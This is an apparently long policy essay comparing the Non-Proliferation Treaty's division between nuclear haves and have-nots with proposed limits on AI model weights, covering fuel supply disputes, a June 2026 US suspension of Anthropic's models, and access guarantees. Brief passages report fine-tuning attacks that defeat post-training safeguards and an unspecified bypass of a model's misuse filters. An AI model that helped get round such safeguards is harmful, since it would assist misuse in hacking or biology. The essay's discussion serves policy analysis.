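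The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is blurry. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and a plant that has reached 4 percent has done about two-thirds of the work needed for bomb-grade material. France reprocesses spent fuel commercially. The NPT forbids neither enrichment nor reprocessing for civilian use. Suppliers provide the fuel but withhold the machinery that makes it, and they depend on the customer's promise not to build that machinery.

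Recent experiments suggest that AI developers could make a similar, imperfect separation by leaving dangerous material out of training. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered out text on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. They then trained the finished models on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few dozen steps. The researchers saw no loss on unrelated tasks. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt, as a search tool might.

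Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tested a narrower form of data filtering in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, published in January 2026. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while leaving neighbouring subjects intact. Filtering individual tokens harmed the model's other abilities less than discarding whole documents did. In their largest model, token filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 7,000 would. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because all of their models were far smaller than the ones governments worry about.

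OpenAI has tried something similar on a model that people use. It filtered some data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data for gpt-oss, whose weights it published in August 2025. Before the release, it retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level of danger. OpenAI ran this test on its own product, and the result may reflect the model's general ability as much as the filtering.

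Klyman and Piliero's claim therefore looks too strong for biology. Very few people need to know how to make a virus spread faster, and a developer can leave that out without much harm to everyone else. The claim holds up much better for hacking, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Filtering also removes facts more reliably than it removes the ability to reason, so a much stronger model might infer what its developer left out, or find it online. The public experiments used small models, so they cannot rule this out.

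If filtering still works in larger models, the charge would be much weaker. Governments could restrict particular subjects instead of general ability, and developers could publish strong models without knowledge of those subjects. Non-holders would keep most of what they want from open weights. The restrictions would still hurt a few people, such as a virologist in Kinshasa who needs the missing knowledge to track an outbreak and would have to ask a foreign company for it.

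Somebody would also have to check the filtering. Hickey, another author in Hatz's review, concludes from the history of a Cold War missile treaty that inspectors need to be able to recognise a technical difference between permitted and forbidden systems. A filtered model differs in what is missing from its training data, which companies keep secret. Inspectors would have to see that data or attack the model themselves, and non-holders would want their own experts among the inspectors.

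### Private owners and a moving frontier

Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two, by Klyman and Piliero's count. Gibbons compares the heads of the leading companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas executives answer to investors. This difference matters much more to Americans than to people in other countries, who can't vote for either. Klyman and Piliero take an idea that would be more useful to those people from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space. A similar clause in a treaty on AI weights would give non-holders a government to complain to.

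Gibbons also contrasts states, which guard their warheads carefully, with the AI industry, which needs to reach as many users as possible. This contrast is a reason to doubt that companies make good custodians, but it overlooks served access, which lets people use a model without having its weights.

The NPT's 1967 cutoff still divides the world because old nuclear weapons still work, and Horowitz and Kahn note that even the crudest one transforms a country's position. AI models age quickly, and Klyman and Piliero list advantages that never plateau among the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A fixed ceiling on AI weights would therefore leave the have-nots further and further behind, which greatly strengthens the charge.

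Because models age, limits on weights could also be temporary, an option that the NPT's drafters lacked. A patent lets an inventor exclude competitors for about 20 years, after which anyone may copy the invention. A limit on weights could work the same way over a much shorter period, and each model could be published once defenders had fixed the software flaws it could find. This would suit hacking better than biology, because patched software stays patched, whereas instructions for a pathogen remain dangerous until vaccines and treatments improve. The holders of the weights would also have to give up control over when models are published, or the delay could become permanent.

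Horowitz and Kahn allow one exception to their view that AI's value is gradual. A superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, so that having one would matter as much as having the bomb. The nuclear comparison would then fit better than it does today, and a plain ban on publishing weights would be the wrong rule, because it would do nothing to stop the race to build a superintelligence first.

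### Rules without five exceptions

Critics of the comparison would start from other precedents. Horowitz and Kahn suggest bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that many countries possess. Klyman and Piliero point to the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, and to a US–Soviet agreement on avoiding dangerous encounters at sea. These precedents largely avoid the haves-and-have-nots charge because they regulate how countries use a technology and leave them free to have it. But a pledge between presidents does not bind a terrorist group that has downloaded a model, and such groups are a main reason for wanting to limit weights.

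Other arms control treaties treat their members more equally than the NPT does. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbid the weapons to every member, with no exception like the NPT's for five nuclear-weapon states. The United States, the last declared holder of chemical weapons, finished destroying its stocks in 2023. Both treaties let members keep dangerous materials for peaceful work, so whether a laboratory complies depends on its purpose as well as the materials it holds. That approach suits a dual-use technology like AI better than the NPT's list of privileged states. But equal rules do not guarantee compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member.

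In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, an episode of a podcast on nuclear dangers, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. That is sensible advice for the United States and China. A country with no leading developer has much less to govern at home, because decisions about which models to publish and whom to serve are made abroad. It would have to wait for the United States and China to finish their own rules before it had any say in those decisions.

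## Are promises of access kept?

Supporters and critics of a limit on weights disagree about whether holders keep their promises of access, whether they restrain themselves, and whether a limit would freeze the gap between them and everyone else. The first question determines whether a trade of benefits for restraint is worth signing at all. A country accepts the restraint when it signs, but receives the benefits over decades, from suppliers whose laws and alliances may change. Nuclear suppliers have made such promises since the 1950s. AI suppliers have made very few to foreign governments, and the closest AI has come to a test was in June 2026, when an American order ended served access to two leading models within hours.

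### What Article IV has delivered

Article IV sets no quantities, so nobody can say what share of the promise suppliers have kept. The steadiest help has come from the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps about 150 countries use radiation and isotopes in medicine, farming and water management. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar rid its main island of the tsetse fly by releasing sterilised males. The programme's fund has a target of roughly €90 million a year, or some €600,000 per country, and the agency spends much more on inspections. Developing countries have complained for decades that members must pay for the inspections through their dues, while contributions to the fund are voluntary.

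Suppliers sold power reactors to countries that could pay, and early on it hardly mattered whether the buyer had joined the treaty. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, although Brazil was outside the treaty and one of its sharpest critics. Africa's only working nuclear power station is in South Africa, which ordered it from France in the 1970s, when it too was outside the treaty and starting to develop a bomb. Members eventually objected, and in 1995 their conference asked suppliers to give preference to non-nuclear states that had joined.

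Suppliers also had a good reason to hold back. Matthew Fuhrmann, whose later study with Yonatan Lupu is the best evidence that the treaty worked, found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Suppliers worried most about the help that did most for a country's independence, and the same is true of weights.

### Fuel for Tarapur

The best-known dispute over a promise to supply nuclear fuel involves India, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for two reactors at Tarapur for thirty years, and India agreed to run them only on American fuel. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, using plutonium from a different reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

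The United States kept supplying Tarapur for a while. In 1978 Congress passed a law that barred nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not open all its nuclear sites to inspection. India refused, because the 1963 agreement required inspection only of Tarapur. In 1980 the American nuclear regulator voted against the next shipments, but President Carter overruled it. The House of Representatives then voted to block the shipments, but the Senate let them through by 48 votes to 46. In 1982 the American and Indian governments agreed that France would take over the supply. China and Russia later provided fuel.

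Each side can accuse the other of breaking faith, since the United States changed the terms halfway through a thirty-year agreement and India had used peaceful assistance to build a bomb. India was not a member of the treaty and Article IV promised it nothing, so the case is weak evidence of how suppliers treat members. It does show that a later legislature can rewrite a supply agreement and that a customer with a single supplier has little protection. India's great advantage was that it had time to look for another seller. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, and India could stretch its fuel by running Tarapur at reduced power.

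### Suppliers set the terms

India's test also prompted seven supplier countries to meet in London in 1975. They formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In guidelines published in 1978, the group called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and in 1992 it made inspection of all a customer's nuclear activities a condition of selling it reactors or fuel. Supporters see these rules as a way to carry out Articles I and III, but many customers saw them as a one-sided revision of Article IV. An IAEA committee that included both suppliers and customers tried from 1980 to 1987 to agree on rules for dependable supply, then gave up.

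The two readings conflict over Iran's enrichment programme. In the 1970s the shah lent a billion dollars towards a French-led enrichment plant in return for a share of its output. After the 1979 revolution the governments disputed the money, and Iran never received any uranium. A German company abandoned a half-built power station at Bushehr, which Russia finished three decades later. Iran cites this history when it says it must enrich its own uranium. But Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that it had broken its inspection agreement. American officials have generally accepted that the treaty does not ban enrichment, but have denied that Article IV creates a specific right to it.

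In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep only a small stockpile, and other governments lifted sanctions in exchange. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had reported that Iran was keeping to its limits, and Iran began to exceed them the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites. Whatever Iran's intentions were, governments that are offered benefits in exchange for restraint will notice that the United States left this agreement after three years.

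India's later treatment is harder for the treaty's defenders to explain. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule requiring full inspection, after American lobbying and despite doubts from Austria, Ireland and New Zealand. India placed its civilian reactors under inspection and kept its military ones out. After its experience with Tarapur, it also wanted more than an ordinary supply contract. The United States promised to help it build a fuel reserve and, if supply ever stopped, to bring together countries such as Russia, France and Britain to restore it. India had stayed out of the treaty and tested bombs, yet it obtained a firmer promise than Article IV gives any member. Washington probably wanted India as a partner against China, and holders of strong AI will probably make exceptions to their access rules for similar reasons.

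### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The most serious attempt to make the supply of reactor fuel dependable began in 2006. NTI offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett towards a fuel reserve under international control, provided that governments added $100 million. They did, and the IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010. No member voted against it, but six abstained, including Brazil, Argentina and South Africa. Some developing countries feared that suppliers would use the reserve as an excuse to deny them enrichment, so countries can buy from it without renouncing enrichment.

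The IAEA's fuel bank opened in 2017 at a metalworks in eastern Kazakhstan, and the fuel arrived in 2019. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to load one large reactor. A member can buy from it at the market price if exceptional circumstances have cut off its supply, it cannot get fuel elsewhere, and the IAEA has no unresolved concerns about its inspections. The agency owns the fuel, and its head decides whether a request meets the conditions, so no supplier has a veto.

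No country appears to have drawn on the bank. It may deter suppliers from cutting anyone off, or customers may simply not have needed it because several companies sell reactor fuel. The bank's one reactor load is a small reserve for a world with more than 400 reactors. It suits countries with one or two reactors, which have the least bargaining power.

### The June 2026 suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to trusted organisations that defend computer systems. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had access to it, including operators of power, water and health services, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

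The order barring foreign nationals arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and led Anthropic to switch off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered even the company's own foreign staff and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it called the flaw narrow and the order a misunderstanding. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Customers lost access to its best models but could still use good older ones.

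The two sides negotiated over the following weeks. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5, as Axios reports from the letter in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide from 1 July. Mythos 5 came back more slowly abroad, and on 30 June Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its foreign partners.

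Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the original report came from researchers at Amazon. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models, including a Chinese one, could do what the report described. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter to block the behaviour, and conceded that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. It promised the American government earlier access to future models, technical staff and computing power for testing, and quick warnings about misuse. Customers abroad therefore regained access to a slightly more restricted product, and the company supplying it now had closer ties to the government that had cut them off.

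### What the government feared

The government gave its reasons piecemeal. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could defeat the model's safeguards, that the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, and that the models had to stay locked until the government had hardened its own systems. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to the company, as described in a Reuters report in Dawn, instead emphasized the fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

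That fear was reasonable, given that Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than nearly all human experts. But Lutnick's order was poorly matched to it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation he cited concerns military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, whereas his order covered every foreign national. It adds that he did not explain which military uses he had in mind. The essay also doubts that the department had the authority. American export rules cover the release of a technology, and a customer who sends a question and receives an answer never sees the weights. The likely counterargument is that a rival could use the answers for distillation.

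Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the order before Congress in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that an order of this type needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. The government and Anthropic were already at odds, because the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. Outsiders cannot tell how much that quarrel influenced the order.

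In 1980 Indian diplomats could watch a regulator, a president and both houses of Congress argue in public over the Tarapur shipments, and could lobby all of them. In 2026 foreign customers learned of the decision after it had taken effect. Nobody had promised them anything, so the episode is better evidence of what served access is worth without a promise than of whether promises are kept.

The order's quick end also offers little reassurance. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so the order shut out Americans as well, and American businesses wanted the models back. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. If companies learn to check nationality reliably, the next order could exclude only foreigners, who have far less influence in Washington. The list of approved organisations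 on 26 June was a step in that direction.

Later events point the same way. Geist (2026) reports in *Why Being Locked Out of Frontier AI is The Sovereignty Threat* that in July the US government was approving customers one at a time for OpenAI's newest model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that in September the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, and that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* reports that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. For a few weeks, Britain, one of America's closest allies, could not be sure which models it would see or when.

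The rules behind these decisions are hard to study. Hess wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (August 2026) that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for its voluntary review of new models. The framework reportedly exempted American open-weight models, the only kind that governments cannot recall.

### Reactions abroad

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France three days after the order. President Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if it could be cut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Clubic reports that Narendra Modi also raised the risk of a unilateral cut-off and wanted democracies to have unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their infrastructure. A spokesman for the European Commission said that emergency measures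 must not discriminate against partners. On 7 July the Commission conceded in an action plan that opaque processes often determine who can use the strongest models (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* quotes Konrad Rieck, of the Technical University of Berlin, who wants Europe to build and run its own models. Paul Röttger, of the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks that Europe cannot match Mythos 5 and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Jonas Geiping, who works in Tübingen, warned against comparisons with nuclear weapons because a cut-off during a diplomatic quarrel would damage ordinary businesses as well as defences.

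African institutions had lost little in practice, since Fable 5 was days old and few organisations anywhere depended on it yet. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* focuses more on the pattern, citing the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption and foreign customers received deliberately weakened products. Those controls collapsed because of freely available software, European pressure and commercial demand. The European Union won relief for its members first, and African states benefited later from a settlement they had not shaped.

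The encryption case suggests that holders give way when customers have an alternative. A limit on weights would remove the alternative that did much to make holders give way in the 1990s. Non-holders would then depend almost entirely on the holders' commercial interest and on any guarantees obtained beforehand.

### Served access and held weights

For a country that can choose, neither served access nor held weights is better in every respect.

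| | Served access | Held weights |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Pay for what you use, at the provider's price | The file is free; machines and engineers cost the same whether busy or idle |
| Privacy | The provider receives every request and may store it | Data can stay in the country if the machines are there |
| Local languages | Whatever the provider supports or lets customers adjust | The user can train the model further on local text |
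| Withdrawal | The provider or its government can end the service at once | Nobody can recall the file, but it will age |

Served access is usually cheaper for small users than running their own machine. A $500,000 machine with sixteen chips, used for four years with electricity at about $20,000 a year, costs roughly $145,000 annually before salaries. If a provider charged $5 per million tokens for a similar model, an invented but plausible price, the same money would buy 29 billion tokens a year. A clerk who used 100,000 tokens on each of 250 working days would need 25 million a year, so a ministry would need nearly 1,200 such clerks before owning the machine became cheaper, and more once it had hired engineers. A large tax office might have that many, but a provincial hospital would probably spend less paying by use.

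Privacy is a clearer reason to hold the weights. Anthropic requires customer data from Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, which it says it needs to study and stop attempts to defeat its safeguards. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists foreign legal access to data among governments' reasons for wanting their own AI. A health ministry that runs a model in its own building need not trust an American company or court with its patients' records. But monitoring also catches criminals, and a model that no provider can monitor hides their use as well as the ministry's. No contract can give the ministry complete privacy and still let the provider detect misuse.

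Privacy also does not guarantee a trustworthy model. In The Indian Express' *In great powers’ AI race, New Delhi’s place will depend on capabilities*, a former Indian ambassador to China recommends keeping Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure. He would require private companies that build on Chinese open weights to at least test them for security and host them locally. Local hosting stops the data from leaving, but testing is still needed because a model could have been trained to give slanted answers or write insecure code.

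With the weights, a university can train a model further on newspapers, court records or textbooks in its own language without anyone's permission. Alibaba's Qwen has more than 150,000 derivative models, according to the ambassador, and Malaysia and Brazil are among the countries building on Chinese models or with Chinese partners. This benefits speakers of languages that commercial providers have little reason to serve. The benefit is smaller where there is little digital text to train on, and *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) finds that only a few countries are investing in national datasets. A leading model accessed through a provider may also handle a mid-sized language better than an older open model that has been trained further locally. Countries should test this before assuming that they need their own model.

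The advantage of holding weights is clearest when a provider or government withdraws service. The June interruption lasted 18 days, about 5 percent of a year. In the earlier example, served access was worth $1 billion a year to a middle-income country and a free open model was worth $800 million. If such an interruption happened every year, the country would lose about $10 million a year with the open model to fall back on and $50 million without it. These averages understate the harm because a government is most likely to cut off service during a crisis, when the customer most needs it.

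### Weights without chips

A common reply is that a country with weights but no chips is just as dependent. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that even someone with the strongest models' weights would usually need the resources of a large company or a state to run them. Joshi cites a finding that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52 percent of the AI infrastructure projects that one American think tank tracked worldwide. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could control every layer of AI, from minerals and energy to models and applications. Their institution, Brookings, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, but the conclusion would be hard to dispute anyway.

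The reply is right about dependence but leaves out how much faster served access can be lost. A supplier can cut off served access immediately. If it stops selling chips, the ones already in the country keep working for years, unless they carry expiring certificates, which Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement might add. Similarly, when India lost fuel deliveries for its Tarapur reactors, it had time to turn to France. Weights and a modest stock of chips together give a country several years to negotiate, find another supplier or wait for a different government.

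Chips can also come with better terms than models. Joshi describes a supercomputer that the United Arab Emirates is to set up in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules that keep the data in the country. Washington can refuse to sell India the next generation of chips, but it would find it much harder to turn off a supercomputer already there. The reply has more force for countries that cannot attract such a deal, and weights that they can run only on a rented foreign cloud give them rather little independence.

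### What would a guarantee have to contain?

Most of the proposals that followed the June suspension come from rich countries, and few concern a treaty. The table separates those published by others from those the author inferred.

| Guarantee | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment for foreign firms in a trade agreement | Published proposal (Geist) | Security exceptions |
| "Trusted partner" status for countries or companies | Discussed by G7 governments | The holder chooses the partners |
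| Access contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats | Published proposal (Röttger) | Needs bargaining power |
| Several suppliers | Published proposal (Tanner and colleagues) | Suppliers under one government can fail together |
| An internationally hosted model | The shared body is a published proposal; its use as a reserve is the author's inference | Needs machines and an advance licence |
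| Weights in escrow | Author's inference from the fuel bank | Theft, ageing, and release of a model that is itself the danger |

Geist wants Canada to use its trade talks with the United States to obtain a legal assurance that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones, with no exclusion by nationality. If that fails, he would settle for priority over other allies, which would help Canada by making everyone else wait longer. The assurance would be valuable, since the June order was an exclusion by nationality. But the current trade agreement lets each country take whatever measures it "considers necessary" for its essential security. An order about a dangerous model would easily fit that exception, so the new clause would have to override it.

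The "trusted partners" scheme has the same drawback. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, it could have covered countries or companies and would have helped them build cyber defences. Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement. In November ten countries, including India, signed a declaration under Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) describes commitments to reduce excessive dependence and set up working groups, neither of which obliges anyone to keep supplying the others. Privileged access for friends would also recreate the division that Jaswant Singh complained of, between countries under a great power's protection and the rest.

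A contract can require a company to give notice, pay refunds and provide a substitute, but no company will promise to disobey its own government. Solicitors Journal advises lawyers to review clauses on export controls, suspension and events beyond the parties' control. Röttger's trade threats, which the European Union can make but Malawi cannot, are meant to influence the government itself.

Buying from several suppliers is the simplest protection, but it works only if their failures are independent. If each service again fails in one year out of ten, two independent ones would both fail in one year out of a hundred. On the earlier invented figures, the country's expected value under a treaty would then rise from $900 million to $990 million, slightly more than it had with no treaty and open weights. If both suppliers are American and one order can stop both, the second adds no protection.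 The country would need an American and a Chinese supplier, systems that could switch between them quickly, and some confidence that Washington and Beijing would not act together. A joint treaty on weights would make joint action more likely, so this protection may weaken just when a non-holder needs it.

A guarantee closer to the fuel bank would put a copy of a strong model beyond any single government's control. The proposed Frontier AI Collaborative, which would have an advanced model of its own, could reserve spare capacity for members that lost their normal supply. Alternatively, companies could deposit weights with an international agency, much as software firms sometimes deposit their source code with a third party in case they go bankrupt. If a holder cut off a country that had kept its commitments, the agency would run the deposited model for that country, at the ordinary price,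 until service resumed. As with the uranium, an official would decide by applying published conditions, and the supplier would have no veto.

Providing access to a hosted model may not count as an export under American law, but handing over its weights probably does, according to the Harvard Law Review's analysis. The United States would therefore have to license the deposit in advance and give up the right to revoke the licence. Otherwise, the reserve could be unavailable in the emergency it was meant for.

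Uranium is easier to bank than a model. It keeps for decades, so one delivery in 2019 is still useful, whereas a deposited model would be out of date within a year or two and companies would have to keep adding new ones. The agency would also need enough computing power to serve the members that might call on it, perhaps for hospitals and power grids if not for whole economies. Theft is also a greater risk with a model, because a thief who copies the deposited weights can publish them to the world, while one who steals a cylinder of low-enriched uranium has only that cylinder, which is still unsuitable for a bomb.

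The hardest problem is that a government may cut off access because it thinks a model is unsafe. The fuel bank deals with a customer who has done nothing wrong and a product that everyone understands. In June the American government's stated worry was partly about the product, because it thought that the safeguards did not work. An agency that kept serving Fable 5 through those 18 days would have overridden a safety decision. That would have been right if Anthropic's account is accurate, and disastrous if the flaw had been as serious as officials feared. One solution is to deposit only models that have been in public use for some months without serious trouble. During a dispute, members would lose the newest model but keep a proven one. Anthropic's customers were in roughly that position in June, when its older models stayed on, but under this arrangement the holder's government could not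 withdraw the older models as well.

The NPT has no penalty for a supplier that withholds peaceful technology without good reason. Escrow could create one if the agency had the power to give the weights to a country after a long and unjustified cut-off. But a holder would then be agreeing that its own bad faith could put strong weights in another government's hands. No holder should agree to that for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, however fair it would be.

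## Do the holders restrain themselves?

Guaranteed access would give non-holders something in return for their restraint, but the holders would still be free to build whatever they liked. Many non-nuclear governments saw the same problem in the 1960s. The identical NPT drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 contained no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one the following month, and the superpowers accepted a version of it.

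In Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each party undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" to end the arms race and disarm. How much this requires depends on how "negotiations" is read. On a narrow reading, which American officials have often favoured, a state that negotiates sincerely for fifty years and fails has kept its promise.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, read the treaty's disarmament clause more strictly. The General Assembly had asked whether threatening or using nuclear weapons was ever legal, and the judges split evenly on part of the answer. But all fourteen agreed that states must both pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament. They set no date, and their opinion was only advisory.

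The Marshall Islands, where the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices, tried to enforce the duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in 2014 by suing all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction over such claims, so only those cases went ahead. In 2016 the court dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. No other government has tried to enforce the duty in court since.

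### Seventy thousand warheads, then twelve thousand

The world had roughly 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 and about 70,000 at the peak in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 12,241 in January 2025, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The 2025 count is 83 percent below the peak and about two-thirds below the 1970 level.

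People who think the nuclear powers kept their word can point to specific measures as well as the totals. A 1987 treaty eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each withdrew thousands of short-range weapons by announcement, without a treaty. Russia later diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Britain and France also cut their arsenals, and France dismantled its nuclear test site in the Pacific.

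Critics reply that the arsenals nearly doubled in the first sixteen years after Article VI took effect and shrank only as the Cold War ended. Most of what the superpowers destroyed was surplus they had built after promising to end the arms race, and they kept enough to destroy each other. The five nuclear-weapon states have never opened negotiations on eliminating their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. China had about 600 warheads by January 2025, far more than a decade earlier.

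Both sides have the numbers right. It seems to me that the nuclear powers ended the arms race for about three decades, late and largely for their own reasons, but did not keep their promise to negotiate disarmament. The cuts made the world safer for a non-nuclear state that signed in 1968, but the treaty gave it no way to force those cuts or to stop the powers from building again.

### What the members received for a permanent treaty

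The non-nuclear states had their best chance to demand more in 1995, when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely as part of a package of political commitments.

| Commitment in 1995 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Complete a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 1996 | Negotiators finished it on time, but it has never entered into force; the US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
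| Begin talks at once on ending production of nuclear material for weapons | The talks have never properly started; the body responsible works by consensus, and Pakistan has blocked them for years |
| Make "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons | The United States and Russia kept cutting for about two decades; no treaty now limits their arsenals |
| Work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone exists |

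The five nuclear-weapon states have largely respected the nuclear test ban treaty, although it never took effect, and none has announced a test explosion since 1996. Voluntary restraint can therefore last a long time, at least when every rival would rather not go first. But a state can also end it with an announcement, and Geo News reports that the possibility that Russia, China and the United States would resume testing was among the worries at the 2026 review conference.

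Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In 2000 the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The 2005 conference failed, partly because the United States was unwilling to reaffirm such commitments. The 2010 conference agreed on a 64-action plan, but no conference has agreed on anything since, as Jiji Press notes in *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026).

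In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada rejected a timetable for talks on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power station it had occupied at Zaporizhzhia. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May, when its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that he would not put the final draft to the members.

Accounts differ on why the conference failed. Jiji blames disagreement over nuclear disarmament, while Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and says a single regional issue also caused each of the two previous conferences to fail. The difference may not matter much, because by the last day, according to Geo News, negotiators had already deleted a direct call for the United States and Russia to begin talks on a successor to New START and any expression of concern about North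 Korea's weapons. If Iran had not been an obstacle, the members would have adopted a text that placed very few demands on the holders.

The UN secretary-general said he was disappointed, according to *UN chief 'disappointed' after nuclear treaty conference fails to reach agreement* (Aydogan, 2026). Russia's foreign ministry did not consider the lack of an agreed document a tragedy, according to a June report by the state news agency RIA Novosti. A nuclear-weapon state can be relaxed about a failed conference because it loses nothing. Six months later, *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), an analysis for the UN's disarmament research institute, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

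### A ban without the holders

In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Unlike the NPT, it forbids every member to make, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join after destroying its weapons, or join first and destroy them by an agreed deadline. The treaty entered into force in January 2021, and more than 70 states have joined.

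All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither they nor any NATO member has joined it. In practice, the treaty restrains countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons, most of them under the NPT. Its supporters hope that it will make nuclear weapons disreputable over time, as earlier treaties did with landmines. That may happen, but so far only countries without nuclear weapons obey the treaty, even though they wrote its rules to apply equally to everyone. Countries without leading AI developers could also write a treaty against superintelligence, but it would have the same weakness unless they could put some pressure on the United States and China.

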